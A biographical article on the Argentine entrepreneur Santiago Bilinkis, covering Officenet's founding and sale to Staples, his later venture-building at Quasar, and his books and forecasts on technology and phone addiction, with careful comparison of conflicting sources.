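# Santiago Bilinkis: from Officenet co-founder to Argentine technology communicator

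## Economics studies and the building and sale of Officenet, to 2010

Santiago Bilinkis, born in Buenos Aires in 1970, is an Argentine economist and entrepreneur who became one of his country's best-known *divulgadores*, people who explain science or technology to the general public. Before that he spent thirteen years at Officenet, an office-supplies seller that he and his university friend Andy Freire founded in Buenos Aires in 1997. The American chain Staples bought it in 2004. Publications still cite Officenet as his credential. The financial daily El Cronista introduced him as its creator when he warned a business audience that certain companies had learned how to make users do what suits those companies. Revista Consejo's *La digitalización del mundo y la economía que se viene* (2015), the write-up of a talk on how digital technology was changing business, describes him as "economist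 and co-founder of Officenet".

### Studies and first jobs

Bilinkis met Freire at the entrance exam for the Universidad de San Andrés, a private university outside Buenos Aires, where both studied economics. Hirai (2013), in *El éxito de Start-Ups basados en Internet a través del Project Management*, an undergraduate thesis at the same university, quotes Freire as saying that Bilinkis finished with the gold medal and Freire with the third-best average. Both men studied on scholarships. Freire (2004), in *¿Qué es ser emprendedor?*, wrote that they came from state schools and kept their scholarships by staying among the four best students every year. He mentioned this because people kept assuming that rich parents had paid for the business.

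The Lifeboat Foundation's *Santiago Bilinkis*, a biography full of links to his own blog and social accounts, lists a degree summa cum laude and the San Andrés Award for 1993. The evidence for the gold medal is therefore his business partner's memory and friendly biographies. No university record confirms it, but nothing contradicts it. His secondary school is less certain, since Freire remembered him coming from the Carlos Pellegrini, while other biographies list the Colegio Nacional de Buenos Aires, Freire's own school. Both are state schools, so the scholarship story is consistent with either.

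Bilinkis and Freire were also both involved in Fundación Iniciativa, a youth organisation that promoted democratic leadership. *Andy Freire*, a profile by Endeavor, a foundation that supports entrepreneurs in emerging countries, credits Freire with co-creating Iniciativa at 18. Bilinkis became the organisation's president at 24, which would be around 1995. The Lifeboat Foundation puts attendance at Iniciativa's events above 20,000, but no independent source confirms this number. In *La cruda realidad*, a chapter about Officenet's first months, Freire (2004) wrote that what he had learned at Iniciativa about group dynamics helped him unite the company's first team.

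Both men took their first corporate jobs at Procter & Gamble, the American consumer-goods group. Freire left after six months to look for a business of his own. Bilinkis stayed for a couple of years, according to the Lifeboat Foundation, and then followed him.

### The founding of Officenet

Freire was helping out at Sparkling, his mentor's company, which delivered bottled water to offices. About 30,000 small firms bought only water from Sparkling, and Freire began to wonder what else they might buy. His mentor, who had found his earlier ideas too clever, told him to try something simple. Freire then proposed selling office supplies by catalogue, a business Staples had already built in the United States.

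Startup Grind's *Santiago Bilinkis (Quasar)* (2014), the notice for a public talk, dates the idea to late 1996 and credits it to both founders. That date is a little hard to reconcile with Freire's recollections. He said the starting capital arrived on 2 January 1997, and he told Hirai that the partners had spent six months on the plan. Unless much of the planning came after the money, the idea dates from closer to mid-1996. Hirai's approximate timeline puts it in June.

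In those six months, the partners wrote a business plan of about a hundred pages and built a spreadsheet that included details such as how many boxes fit in a van and how many calls a telephone seller could take in a day. They flew to the United States to check their assumptions. In Argentina, they hired a stationery shop to teach them the trade. They also visited another firm under a cover story, saying that Bilinkis had an uncle with premises in Once, a wholesale district of Buenos Aires, and that the family could not decide between a toy shop and a stationer's.

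The money for Officenet came from angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies in return for shares. Startup Grind's notice lists four but doesn't name them. Freire named one, Guillermo Schettini, a businessman with interests from finance to restaurants. They had met when Freire was asking executives for career advice in his last months at university, and Schettini had asked him whether he would rather be president of Citibank or own a small firm with his own name on it. Some years later, Freire wrote, Schettini led the $7 million investment that started Officenet.

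Werner, in *Officenet Staples Together $34M*, a trade-press report on a later funding round, also gives $7 million for 1997 but attributes it to "PCP Group". The two accounts probably describe the same money, though it may not all have come at once. Freire recalled that stock and unpaid invoices tied up half the initial investment within six months, when the firm had sold barely $1 million of goods, and that the investors then put in more. Half of $7 million would be a lot to tie up at that level of sales, so perhaps the initial investment was smaller and $7 million was the total.

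Freire had to persuade the investors, who did not know Bilinkis, to let him in. The partners then divided the work, with Freire taking staff and sales and Bilinkis taking logistics and technology. By Freire's account, Bilinkis did not know much about technology at that point, but he was able and would learn fast. Bilinkis, who later made a living explaining technology, came to the subject as an economist who had to get a warehouse and an ordering system to work.

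Freire described the partnership as noisy. He called himself the pusher and Bilinkis the more reflective and intellectual of the two, and said that new employees were frightened when they heard the two shouting at each other just to decide something. All of this is Freire's own account, in which he naturally presents himself as the initiator.

### How the business worked

Officenet promised to deliver standard office goods within 24 hours. Customers chose from an illustrated catalogue and ordered by telephone at 303-4444, a number the founders had bought from an elderly woman for $500 because it was easy to remember. Telephone sellers also called firms to offer deals, and an account manager looked after each customer once the first order was in. The partners pinned up a list, visible to everybody, that ranked the telephone sellers in green, yellow and red. Freire later called the practice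 half mercenary.

The first employees started on 1 April 1997. There were more than twenty of them, most about 20 years old and without experience. Their chairs had arrived at eleven the night before, and Bilinkis had assembled them. Sales began on 1 May. For the first three weeks the orders came from friends, who forgave the company when it sent fax machines instead of the paper they had asked for. The company received one order a day in the first week and seven to ten a day from the third week.

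Officenet then ran into unexpected problems. City rules banned vans from unloading in the centre after seven in the morning, two hours before most offices opened, so the company rented premises there, dropped off the day's boxes early and delivered them from that point. A worse problem emerged after six months. The founders had assumed, from what they had seen in the United States, that customers would post their cheques, and had assigned one employee to register them. She eventually told them that almost nothing had come in, on sales of nearly $1 million. That same afternoon the partners stopped a young man carrying an Officenet box and, without introducing themselves, asked what he thought of the company. He praised its speed, its catalogue and, most of all, the fact that it never came to collect payment.

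More capital from its investors and easier terms from its suppliers saved Officenet. Suppliers in Argentina send someone to collect cheques from their customers, and by 2004 a tenth of Officenet's payroll went on collection, including a fleet of motorcyclists.

Freire gave two conflicting accounts of this period. In 2004 he wrote that at the beginning everything turned out differently from the plan. Nine years later Hirai quoted him as saying that the company had kept to its plan month by month with a very low rate of error. The earlier account deserves more trust because it is closer to the events and includes details about the vans and the cheques. Endeavor selected the founders for its support programme, and dates the selection to 1997.

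### Submarino, Brazil and the $34 million

The founders had not planned to build an internet company or to operate outside Argentina. Freire described both as opportunities that arose and suited a firm that already delivered from a catalogue. The web gave the same customers another way to order the same goods. It also attracted Submarino, a Brazilian web retailer that sold to consumers and wanted a business that sold to companies. Submarino began to acquire Officenet in 1999, and the merger closed on 29 February 2000. In August of that year, Officenet opened in Brazil, with an office and warehouse in São Paulo.

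Officenet's merger with Submarino lasted less than a year. Technology shares crashed in the spring of 2000, and by the end of the year new investors in Officenet had reportedly forced the companies to separate. Submarino's chief executive, Antonio Bonchristiano, said at the time that the two companies might look for things to learn from each other but would otherwise operate separately.

Werner reported the split together with the investment round that followed it. BancBoston Capital led the $34 million round, joined by CRI America-BSCH, TH Lee Internet Investments, Latin America Enterprise Fund and Latin Rim Fund. The report is undated but probably comes from December 2000 or the first months of 2001. The separation took place at the end of 2000, and the report refers to the market's troubles "in April" without giving a year, which suggests that the next April had not yet come.

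Werner's figures are the best available on the company's size at that moment: more than 22,000 active clients in Argentina and Brazil, 400 employees, over 10,000 products and expected sales of $43 million for the year. The company also reported online sales of about $1.8 million a month, which it said was more than half of its total. These figures are consistent, as the monthly amount comes to $21.6 million a year, almost exactly half of $43 million. However, they all came from the company, which released them while it was celebrating. Sebastian Valdez, a vice president at BancBoston Capital, praised Officenet as "a real company, not another dotcom".

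By March 2001 Officenet was also pursuing larger customers. CNNMoney's *News from Latin America* (2001) described ordering sites that the firm built for individual clients and linked to their purchasing software. Managers could set a site to show each employee only the products he or she was allowed to order. About 40 companies in Argentina had signed up within a month, and Brazil was next. Officenet had planned to charge for the service but made it free because, according to Freire, that was the best way to win clients and lock them in.

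Later biographies give larger figures for the company. Endeavor's profile of Freire says it grew to more than $80 million in sales and almost 1,000 employees within five years. STVP's *Andy Freire*, a biography from Stanford University's entrepreneurship programme, says it reached almost a thousand employees in four. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography gives close to 1,000 people and over $100 million in revenue, without a date. None of these figures is audited, and all three come from pages that exist to present one founder or the other. The company could have grown that much by the time of the sale. But Endeavor's five years imply that it did so by 2002, which would have meant more than doubling its staff and nearly doubling its sales within about eighteen months, during a national collapse.

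The same caution applies to the Lifeboat Foundation biography's list of ten backers, which includes Goldman Sachs, George Soros and KKR. Werner's report supports three of the names: Thomas H. Lee's firm, the Boston bank and Santander. Some of the others may have become backers through Submarino.

### Two Harvard cases and a crisis

Walter Kuemmerle, who taught Harvard Business School's course on international entrepreneurship, co-wrote two teaching cases on Officenet. The first, *Making Entrepreneurship Work in Argentina*, written with William Coughlin, is about building a new company in Argentina. It is dated 25 January 2000, five weeks before the Submarino merger closed. *After the Merger*, written with Meredith Collura, followed on 3 August 2001 and covers the company's position after the deal.

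According to Endeavor, more than 25 universities have taught the Officenet case. The case shows that, even before Staples bought Officenet, people with no stake in the company thought its problems were worth teaching. It doesn't show that the company was successful, since business schools write cases about troubled firms as readily as successful ones.

Four months after the second case, Argentina's economy collapsed. The government froze bank deposits and stopped paying its foreign debt in December 2001, and in January 2002 it gave up the fixed rate of one peso to the dollar. Officenet stood to lose a lot because it sold on credit in pesos and had foreign funds among its owners.

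The largest gap in Officenet's public history is how it survived the 2001 crisis. Freire's *La cruda realidad*, published in May 2004, soon after the crisis, describes the missing chairs of 1997 but not the events of 2001. Two of its remarks help a little. Freire wrote that money invested in Brazil had earned a better return than money invested in Argentina. He also wrote that most of Officenet's shareholders were institutional funds, whose head offices' views on Latin America affected what their directors would approve. A second market and the cash from the $34 million round, raised about a year before the crash, may partly explain the firm's survival, but this is a guess from the circumstances that no independent source confirms.

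It is also unclear exactly when Bilinkis took charge, because no independent source dates the handover. HiCue Speakers, an agency that promotes his talks, says he went through every stage, from the first idea to chief executive of a leading company in Argentina and Brazil. Werner, at the time of the funding round, and CNNMoney, in March 2001, both named Freire as chief executive. Freire then moved on to Axialent, a company he founded with Fred Kofman. Axialent's funding closed on 7 February 2003, and the Stanford biography lists Freire as its chief executive. Bilinkis therefore most likely took over between the spring of 2001 and 2003, and ran Officenet through part of the crisis or its aftermath.

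### The sale to Staples and after

Staples bought Officenet in the last quarter of its 2004 financial year, between the end of October 2004 and 29 January 2005. Staples (2005) announced the purchase in one line of a list of achievements in its annual results, describing Officenet as an office-products delivery business in Argentina and Brazil. The purchase was part of a wider expansion abroad. GlobeSt, a property trade publication, counted nine countries that Staples had added that year, most of them in Europe.

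Staples did not disclose what it paid for Officenet, but its accounts show that all its acquisitions that year cost $111.7 million in total, net of the cash they held. Officenet cost less than that, possibly much less, since the total included several European purchases. Investors had put at least $41 million into Officenet over the years, counting the $7 million and the $34 million. The available evidence therefore does not show whether they did well out of the sale or whether it made the founders a fortune.

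Bilinkis stayed on under the new owner for more than five years. The company started one of the country's first corporate blogs in 2006. It opened its first two shops in 2008, although Freire had written in 2004 that he had never believed in that line of business. During this period Staples, its owner, claimed that Officenet was the largest company in South America selling to other businesses online. While at Officenet, Bilinkis also helped found Wanako Games, a video-game developer.

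He left in May 2010 and published an open farewell letter on his blog, describing his departure in the title as the end of an era in his life. That year he took a course in Silicon Valley at Singularity University, which teaches about fast-changing technologies. He and Freire later worked together again at Quasar Ventures, which devised its own new businesses and recruited people to run them.

The company continued after both founders left, and its name changed several times. It took the Staples brand in 2011. Early in 2018, the Argentine business was bought by HC Corporation, the holding company of Héctor Colella, who also owned the logistics firm OCASA. Shareholders voted that March to restore the old legal name, according to *Staples Argentina S.A* (2018), a notice in Argentina's official gazette, Boletín Oficial. The notice also shows that the founders had first registered the firm as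 Office Express S.A.

The right to use the Staples brand expired, and in 2021 the shops were renamed Alot. El Cronista reported 18 shops at the time, with 180 employees and a range that now included gaming equipment and food. Sales had fallen by a quarter in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Alot still counted more than 20,000 small and medium-sized firms among its regular customers, close to the number of active clients Officenet had claimed in two countries twenty years earlier.

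## Later companies, investing and nonprofit boards

As far as public evidence shows, Bilinkis never ran another company after Officenet. Other people led his main later ventures, while his role was some combination of investing, advising and serving on the board. His biographies tend to call all of this co-founding, but press reports often name only the people who managed the companies.

### Wanako Games

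The first of these ventures, Wanako Games, was a video-game studio that opened in Santiago, Chile, in 2002, during his Officenet years. It became known for small downloadable console games. One of them, *Assault Heroes*, came out on Microsoft's Xbox Live Arcade in December 2006. Two months later Vivendi Games (2007), whose Sierra Online division had worked on the game with Wanako, announced that it had bought the studio. Vivendi called Wanako the largest game developer in Latin America and did not disclose the price.

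Vivendi merged its games business with Activision, and in 2008 a Montreal company now called Behaviour Interactive took over Wanako. Under Behaviour, the Chilean team developed the hit mobile game *Fallout Shelter*. Behaviour shut the studio in November 2017 and moved some of the staff to Montreal, where it saw a better supply of talent. About 30 people lost their jobs, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Behaviour closes Santiago studio*.

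Bilinkis's role in Wanako is unclear. Vivendi's announcement names Esteban Sosnik as founder and Tiburcio de la Cárcova as creative director, and does not mention Bilinkis. AmCham Chile, the country's American chamber of commerce, describes Sosnik and de la Cárcova as the two partners who formed the company, with backing from the Argentine internet entrepreneur Wenceslao Casares. A Stanford biography, STVP's *Wences Casares*, names Casares as the founder. The Lifeboat Foundation lists Bilinkis as a co-founder, and StartupIntros, an investor database, lists a board seat for him from 2002 to 2006.

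He worked at Officenet in Buenos Aires throughout those years, so he can hardly have managed a studio in Chile. Endeavor's profile lists Freire as an investor in Wanako and a member of its board, and Bilinkis probably had much the same role, perhaps from an earlier date. According to the Lifeboat Foundation biography, he also co-founded a start-up called Senstand and sat on the boards of the brewer Otro Mundo and the marketing agency Latin 3. No independent source confirms any of these three roles.

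### Restorando

Restorando, an online restaurant-booking service, started in Buenos Aires in October 2010, five months after Bilinkis left Officenet. It copied the American service OpenTable. According to VentureBeat's *More cash for clones*, diners filtered restaurants by cuisine, district and price, or by tags such as "romantic", then read the reviews and picked a time. Booking was free for diners, and some tables came with a discount.

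Restorando supplied restaurants with an electronic reservations book that took bookings at any hour and kept a record of customers so that restaurants could invite them back. By 2019 restaurants were paying a percentage on each booking for which the diner showed up, plus a monthly fee if they wanted a better version of the software. Many switched off online booking once their busiest shift had begun because they feared getting more customers than they could serve. Frank Martin, who ran the company, was campaigning against this practice when he described the business in El Cronista's *Restorando ya opera como The Fork que busca posicionarse en América Latina*.

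By February 2012 Restorando listed more than 800 restaurants in Argentina and Brazil, according to *Restorando Closes $3.2M Series A Round* (2012), an announcement by Atomico, one of its investors. In August 2013 Restorando reported more than 2 million diners and a new investment of $13.3 million, which brought its total funding to $17 million. By early 2019 it had about 4.5 million users a year and 3,500 bookable restaurants in eight countries, the travel-industry publication PhocusWire reported when TheFork, TripAdvisor's restaurant-booking arm, bought the company.

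That purchase closed on 27 February 2019, according to Marval (2019), the law firm that advised TripAdvisor. Press coverage ran into March. Some biographies, including the World Economic Forum's profile of Freire, date the purchase to 2018. The buyer did not disclose the price, so what Bilinkis earned from the sale is not publicly known. TheFork retired the Restorando name that July and kept Martin on as its head for Latin America. TTR Data, which tracks corporate deals, later recorded TheFork's decision to close in Argentina and Brazil.

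Sources disagree about who founded Restorando. LAVCA's *Atomico Leads Investment Round for Restorando.com* (2011), an announcement republished by an association of investors in Latin America, names Franco Silvetti and Martin as the founders and lists Bilinkis and Freire as board members. A year later, Atomico called Bilinkis and Freire the company's angel investors. El Cronista named only Martin and Silvetti as co-founders when it covered the sale. However, Bilinkis's entry in *Restorando Funding Information*, on the start-up site Wellfound, lists him as a co-founder, and *Franco Silvetti*, on the French financial database Zonebourse, lists all four men as founders.

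An interview in The Next Web's *Is Quasar Ventures the new Rocket Internet for Latin America?* (2013) largely reconciles the two descriptions. Martin and Silvetti managed the business, but Bilinkis and Freire had given it seed money and hands-on help from the start, so Bilinkis could reasonably call himself a co-founder. Still, it is safer to describe him as an angel investor and board member, as the announcements made at the time did, even though the people making them had every reason to advertise the famous names.

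### Quasar Ventures

In 2012 Bilinkis, Freire and Pablo Simón Casarino, an early Officenet employee, set up Quasar Ventures to repeat the approach the Officenet partners had used at Restorando. Quasar was a company builder, or in Bilinkis's words "a company that builds companies". Unlike an ordinary investment fund, which waits for entrepreneurs to bring it projects, Quasar meant to devise business ideas itself, recruit founders to run them and supply the first money.

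Quasar planned to get ideas from brainstorming sessions or from businesses that already worked in other countries. It would choose the Latin American country that offered the best market, adapt the idea to it and look for someone to take charge. Casarino was happy to consider people whose previous company had failed, reasoning that they had already made a beginner's mistakes. Quasar would then put in seed money and use its contacts to find outside investors. It expected to end up with 45% of any company that raised money at a valuation of at least $1 million.

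The partners called this "parallel entrepreneurship", and the size of the founders' stake was a sensitive subject. Rocket Internet, the German company builder run by the Samwer brothers, paid its managers high salaries and gave them very little of the business. Quasar claimed to do the reverse and treat its chief executives as entrepreneurs. When a Twitter user compared the two firms, Bilinkis replied, "We don't have ANYTHING to do with the Samwers." Casarino, asked about the comparison by The Next Web, acknowledged some resemblance before listing the differences. A 45% stake is large for a backer that provides only the initial funding, but Quasar also contributed the idea and a good deal of work.

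Quasar announced its launch on 28 March 2013 with $5.4 million from a group led by Emergence Capital Partners, a Californian fund that had also led Restorando's 2012 round. Casares, the backer of Wanako, also invested. Quasar planned to develop ten technology companies in four years, according to LAVCA's *Quasar Ventures Launches With $5.4 Million Influx Led By Emergence Capital* (2013). The money averaged $540,000 per company before Quasar's own costs, so the model could work only if other investors also funded the companies.

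The Next Web attributed the investors' confidence to the founders' record and reported, without citing a source, that Staples had paid $23.2 million for Officenet. If that figure is right, Officenet's investors, who had put in at least $41 million, lost money as a group on the sale that made the founders' reputation.

Casarino was Quasar's chief executive. Bilinkis wrote on his blog that he would give Quasar almost all of his time. Startup Grind's notice for a talk in March 2014 listed his title as "alchemist", but it is hard to tell from that what he did there.

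By the end of 2014 Quasar was claiming five companies, 225 new jobs and $40 million of investment, figures that PanamericanWorld, a business site, published with an interview with Casarino. One of the five was Restorando, which is older than Quasar. The other four were:

- Avenida, an online shop modelled on Amazon
- Rodati, a site for buying new cars
- Trocafone, which bought and resold second-hand phones and other electronics
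- Handouts, a tablet program that let teachers set and mark schoolwork without paper

Four companies in 21 months was close to the pace the plan required. They show both of Quasar's ways of finding ideas. Avenida openly copied an existing business. Trocafone suited Brazil and Argentina but not the United States, where Casarino thought phones were too cheap for a second-hand market to matter. Handouts was aimed at American schools because few schools in Latin America used tablets.

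Two companies received most of the money. The individual investments that PanamericanWorld lists add up to about $36 million, including $16.5 million for Restorando and $17.5 million for Avenida. Avenida raised its money in a September 2014 round led by the New York fund Tiger Global and the South African group Naspers. Rodati and Trocafone had raised about $1 million each. Avenida's round was more than three times Quasar's own starting capital, and without it the listed total would have been about half as large. Casarino hoped to bring total investment to $150 million during 2015.

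There is no good evidence that Quasar reached ten companies by 2017. LAVCA's *Quasar* (2016) still described the firm as creating two or three a year. Waveup's *Quasar Ventures (Quasar Builders)*, an entry in a commercial database that uses the firm's later name, lists at least 13 investments, the last in May 2022. They include OpenZeppelin, which makes security tools for blockchain software, but the entry doesn't separate companies that Quasar built from those it only backed. It also reports that Quasar's fund has since closed, but dates the fund to 2018, five years after the launch, so its details may be unreliable.

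Waveup records two exits, meaning sales or flotations that let investors take their money out. One was Restorando. The other may be Sirena, a start-up that Zenvia, a Brazilian communications-software company, acquired. The World Economic Forum's profile credits Freire with co-founding Sirena but doesn't connect it with Quasar or Bilinkis, so Bilinkis's part in it is unproven. Trocafone raised a further round in November 2015. The same profile, on a page with a 2024 copyright notice, lists Freire as a director of Trocafone and calls it the leading reseller of used phones in Brazil. Neither source gives an outcome for Avenida, which had attracted the most money, or for Rodati.

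Bilinkis's involvement in Avenida seems to have ended in 2018, according to StartupIntros and Zonebourse. Zonebourse also lists him as the founder of Avenida's legal entity in 2013. The two databases share so many of his dates that they probably draw on the same CV, and they should count as one source.

### Sirius Tech and Starlight Ventures

His later investing is less well documented. StartupIntros lists him as a founding partner of Sirius Tech since January 2019 and a venture partner at Starlight Ventures since January 2021. A venture partner usually helps an investment firm find and advise companies but doesn't manage its money. Zonebourse lists Bilinkis as an adviser to Starlight, which it describes as an investor in very young companies in the United States, and doesn't mention Sirius Tech. Favikon, a site that ranks online personalities, also lists him as a venture partner at Starlight.

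The connection with Starlight is therefore likely, though its exact nature is unclear, while the one with Sirius Tech appears in only one database. The databases cite no public document in which either firm confirms his role. Bilinkis doesn't advertise either position. The summary on his website names only Officenet among his companies, also omitting Wanako, Restorando and Quasar, and his speaking agency, HiCue Speakers, does the same.

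### Nonprofit boards and the Konex award

His unpaid roles began while he was still at Officenet, with a seat on the board of Endeavor's Argentine foundation. The Lifeboat Foundation and Startup Grind both mention the seat. The databases date it from 2000 to 2010, but Startup Grind's notice still listed him as a board member in March 2014. Either he stayed longer or the organisers copied an old biography. Endeavor's profile of Freire, who chaired the foundation until 2014, doesn't settle the question.

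Sources also disagree about his role at CIPPEC, a public policy research institute in Buenos Aires. Startup Grind lists him as a member of its board of administration, and the databases list him there from 2001 to 2008. The Lifeboat Foundation calls him a former president of the institute, but board membership is better supported. He also sat on a private-sector advisory board for Prosperar, which was the government's agency for attracting investment, though Startup Grind describes it as a foundation.

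Both databases also list him as a board member of Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organisation, from 2015. Only StartupIntros lists a post at the Fulbright Commission in Argentina, which runs academic exchanges with the United States, from 2014 to 2018, and another as patron of his old university, San Andrés, from 2014 to 2022. No statement from Chequeado, Fulbright or the university supports these dates, so they are best treated as approximate.

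The Konex award is better documented. Fundación Konex, an Argentine cultural foundation, gives prizes in a different area of public life each year, returning to business and community institutions once a decade. In 2018 a jury of 20 earlier winners chose 100 people for their work between 2008 and 2017, five in each of 20 fields. All 100 were to receive a diploma of merit that September, and one person in each field would also win a platinum prize, according to El Cronista's *Quiénes son los 100 premiados de los Konex 2018 en Instituciones Comunidad* (2018).

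The newspaper La Nación (2023) confirms that Bilinkis was honoured as one of the most innovative people of the decade. HiCue Speakers describes the award as being for the decade's most innovative entrepreneurs. Neither says he won the platinum prize, so he most likely received the diploma, as one of five people in his field. The jury considered a period that covers his last two years at Officenet and nearly all of his time at Quasar.

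## Blog, talks and books, to 2023

Bilinkis was already writing about science for the general public while he ran Officenet. HiCue Speakers advertises him as both a *divulgador tecnológico* (from *divulgar*, to make widely known) and a *futurólogo*, or forecaster. These are different jobs, and for some years he also did a lot of forecasting.

### The blog and an early TEDx talk

On his blog, *Riesgo y Recompensa* ("Risk and Reward", a phrase from investing), he wrote in a chatty tone about start-ups and science. In a March 2010 post, Bilinkis (2010) passed on a Uruguayan investor's reports from Silicon Valley, raved about a video of a robotic hand and mentioned his earlier post on infinite life. That post had touched on the ideas of Ray Kurzweil, an American futurist who expects runaway progress in computing to transform human beings by about 2045. Biographical pages call the blog one of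 the most popular in Latin America on technology and entrepreneurship, but give no readership figures.

Bilinkis spoke at TEDxPatagonia in Santiago, Chile, on 30 July 2009, ten months before he left Officenet. TEDx events are conferences that local volunteers organise under licence from TED, the American series of short talks. TED (2009) lists his subject as the three big lies people tell themselves to justify not following their dreams. He had wanted to be an inventor as a child, according to a profile on RedUsers, a technology site, but this was a businessman's motivational talk and did not deal with inventions. The other speakers and performers included a classical guitarist and a football official.

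### Singularity University

The March 2010 post was mainly about Singularity University, which he had come across a few weeks before. Kurzweil founded it with Peter Diamandis, a physician who promoted private spaceflight, and Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009).

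The school offered a ten-day course for business people and a ten-week one, and Bilinkis wanted to take the longer one. He had never studied abroad. He also told his readers, presumably half joking, that he had wasted almost all his years as a student, although he was a gold medallist. The price worried him because he earned in pesos. Nature Asia-Pacific (2010) reported that students paid $25,000 for the ten weeks, including food, and received no degree or credits. Bilinkis wrote that he was saving up to go at some point, and he was there within about three months.

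Bilinkis (2010) described the opening in a post the next day. The speakers included Larry Brilliant, who helped lead the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Bilinkis had expected a room full of nerds but found social leaders, ethicists and artists among the scientists. The only other Argentine was Emiliano Kargieman, who later founded the satellite company Satellogic.

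The students had to learn the state of fields such as biotechnology, robotics and AI, work out what opportunities, risks and moral dilemmas arose where those fields met, and form teams that would each take on one of five world problems. These were drinking water, waste, local carbon-neutral energy, food production, and settling other planets so that humanity's survival would not depend on one.

Bilinkis said he was impressed. A reporter for Nature Asia-Pacific who spent some days there was less enthusiastic, describing it as a mixture of think tank, adventure camp for geeks and business networking party. The reporter also noted that Kurzweil's predictions made most scientists squirm. Much of what Bilinkis later explained to Argentines came from this school and its founders, who were much more optimistic than most scientists.

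Bilinkis stayed connected with the school afterwards. He proposed a trip there to the Buenos Aires city government, and city officials went with 15 to 20 business people. In its coverage of the trip, El Cronista described him as the school's unpaid ambassador in Argentina. An interviewer for the newspaper wrote that since the course Bilinkis had enjoyed the discomfort of knowing that a different world was coming.

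### TEDxRíodelaPlata and "2111"

Before he went to California, Bilinkis helped to organise the first TEDxBuenosAires, in April 2010. About 1,400 people attended the free event at the La Rural exhibition centre, where the 20 speakers included the basketball player Manu Ginóbili. Startup Grind credits Bilinkis with then developing its successor, TEDxRíodelaPlata. He was one of several organisers, and LACNIC's speaker biography *Gerry Garbulsky* names Garbulsky, a physicist and former consultant, as TEDxRíodelaPlata's founder and director. La Nación (2022) describes TEDxRíodelaPlata as a non-profit initiative that began in 2009, so its organisers evidently count the 2010 event and its preparation as part of the initiative.

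One edition of the event drew about 10,000 people, and another 65,000 watched live online, according to La Nación's *Marketing personal*, an article on what a TEDx talk does for a CV. That year 1,257 people applied to speak. The event was a good place for Bilinkis, who was becoming a public explainer, to learn which talks hold an audience and to become known.

Biographies also mention a 2013 appearance in "2111", a Discovery Channel documentary series about life a hundred years on, alongside Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher who wants medicine to stop ageing. HBO Max's page for one episode, *Longevity* (2011), dates the series to 2011, but that episode belongs to a second season, so he may have appeared in a later instalment. No independent source confirms his part. The series' subjects include robots, transport, enhanced bodies and very long lives, and are close to those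 of his next book.

### *Pasaje al futuro*

Sudamericana, part of Penguin Random House, published his first book in November 2014 and a second edition in 2015. The publisher's English catalogue, which lists the book as *Ticket to the Future*, gives its premise that science had changed more in ten years than in the previous five centuries because computing power grows exponentially. That comparison can't be measured, but Bilinkis explained the reasoning behind it in a talk from the same period, reported by Revista Consejo. He said that computers double in power about every two years, and that once something becomes digital information, computers can read, copy and rewrite it, so it starts to change at their speed. The genomes of plants, animals and people were already digital information, so life had become "programmable". Machines had also begun to read signals from the brain, so artificial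 limbs could be connected to the nervous system.

Photography was one of his favourite examples. He told El Cronista that people were taking more pictures than ever, yet Kodak, the world's biggest photography company, had gone bankrupt. He said money would be next, and he compared banks that tried to stop the change by law to someone trying to hold back a river with one hand.

The back cover of *Pasaje al futuro* (2014) goes further, claiming that the first person able to live a thousand years has probably already been born and that replacing a diseased organ with an artificial one is not so far off. The first claim cannot be tested for centuries, but the longest human life on record is still 122 years, and it ended in 1997. Surgeons were already implanting artificial hearts in 2014, mostly to keep patients alive until a donor heart arrived, and that was still their main use a decade later.

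In the undated El Cronista interview, Bilinkis predicted that digital money would arrive in five years, self-driving cars in ten and technologically improved bodies in twenty. The interview dates from around 2015, since he says in it that the world of the twentieth century ended 15 years ago. Digital money arrived more or less on time if the phrase means paying by phone, which Argentines now do every day, often through Mercado Pago, an app that started outside the banking system. The forecast failed if he meant currencies that would do without banks, because banks still exist and run payment apps themselves.

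The forecast about cars was half right. He said that driverless cars would be commercially available in ten years, and by 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was selling rides in driverless taxis in several American cities. He also imagined that drivers would get out, send the car away and tell it when to come back, which would end the traffic caused by people looking for parking. Private owners could not do that in 2025. His reasoning is weak here because, although a car's software may improve as fast as computing does, the car also has to satisfy regulators, insurers and other people on the street, whose acceptance does not grow at that pace.

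Bilinkis's worst prediction was about creativity. Asked what would remain out of technology's reach, he called creativity the last and most distant bastion, and concluded that developing it was the best use of children's time. Within a decade, programs were writing stories and painting pictures on request. By November 2023 he had publicly changed his mind, telling a business audience that the power of AI lay precisely in its capacity to create, as La Nación reported.

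### *Guía para sobrevivir al presente*

The change in his attitude to technology can be dated fairly exactly to March 2018, when he devoted an episode of his radio column to people's increasingly addictive relationship with their phones. He became absorbed in the subject, and it led to his second book, published in 2019. In *Guía para sobrevivir al presente*, a Revista BCR article that introduced the book and shared its title, Bilinkis (2019) wrote that his first book had been enthusiastic about what technology would bring and that his view had begun to change about two years earlier.

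Bilinkis begins the book's argument by asking readers to identify the buyer, the seller and the product when they use Facebook, Instagram or Gmail. Advertisers pay, so they are the buyers. The company that made the app collects the money, so it is the seller. The product must then be the user's time and attention. To capture that attention, companies hire experts in neuroscience, psychology and behavioural economics, and use algorithms to choose whatever is most likely to keep the user there. While a deodorant competes with other deodorants, Facebook competes for the user's time with Spotify, Fortnite, chats with friends and sleep.

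As evidence for the last of these, he cited Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, who said in April 2017 that the company was ultimately competing with sleep. Bilinkis took this as an open admission that Netflix would damage its customers' health for profit, and thought it worse than the tobacco companies, which had at least been on the defensive. But Hastings went on to say that sleep was a very large pool of time, so he may have meant that Netflix had a lot of room to grow.

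Netflix also doesn't fit the argument well. In 2017 it carried no advertising and made its money from subscriptions, so its viewers were its customers. It still wanted them to stay up late, presumably because people who watch little tend to cancel. If so, the problem isn't limited to free services funded by advertisers, and paying for an app would not protect anyone from it.

Bilinkis's figures are weaker than his reasoning. He surveyed 1,500 people for the radio column and found that 97% thought others were addicted to their phones, while three in four called their own relationship with their devices addictive. Almost 40% of those under 25 said they would rather go a month without sex than without their phone. He doesn't say how he found the respondents. If they were mainly listeners who chose to answer questions about phone addiction, the results are weak evidence about Argentines in general.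 The respondents' own use of the word "addictive" is also far from a diagnosis.

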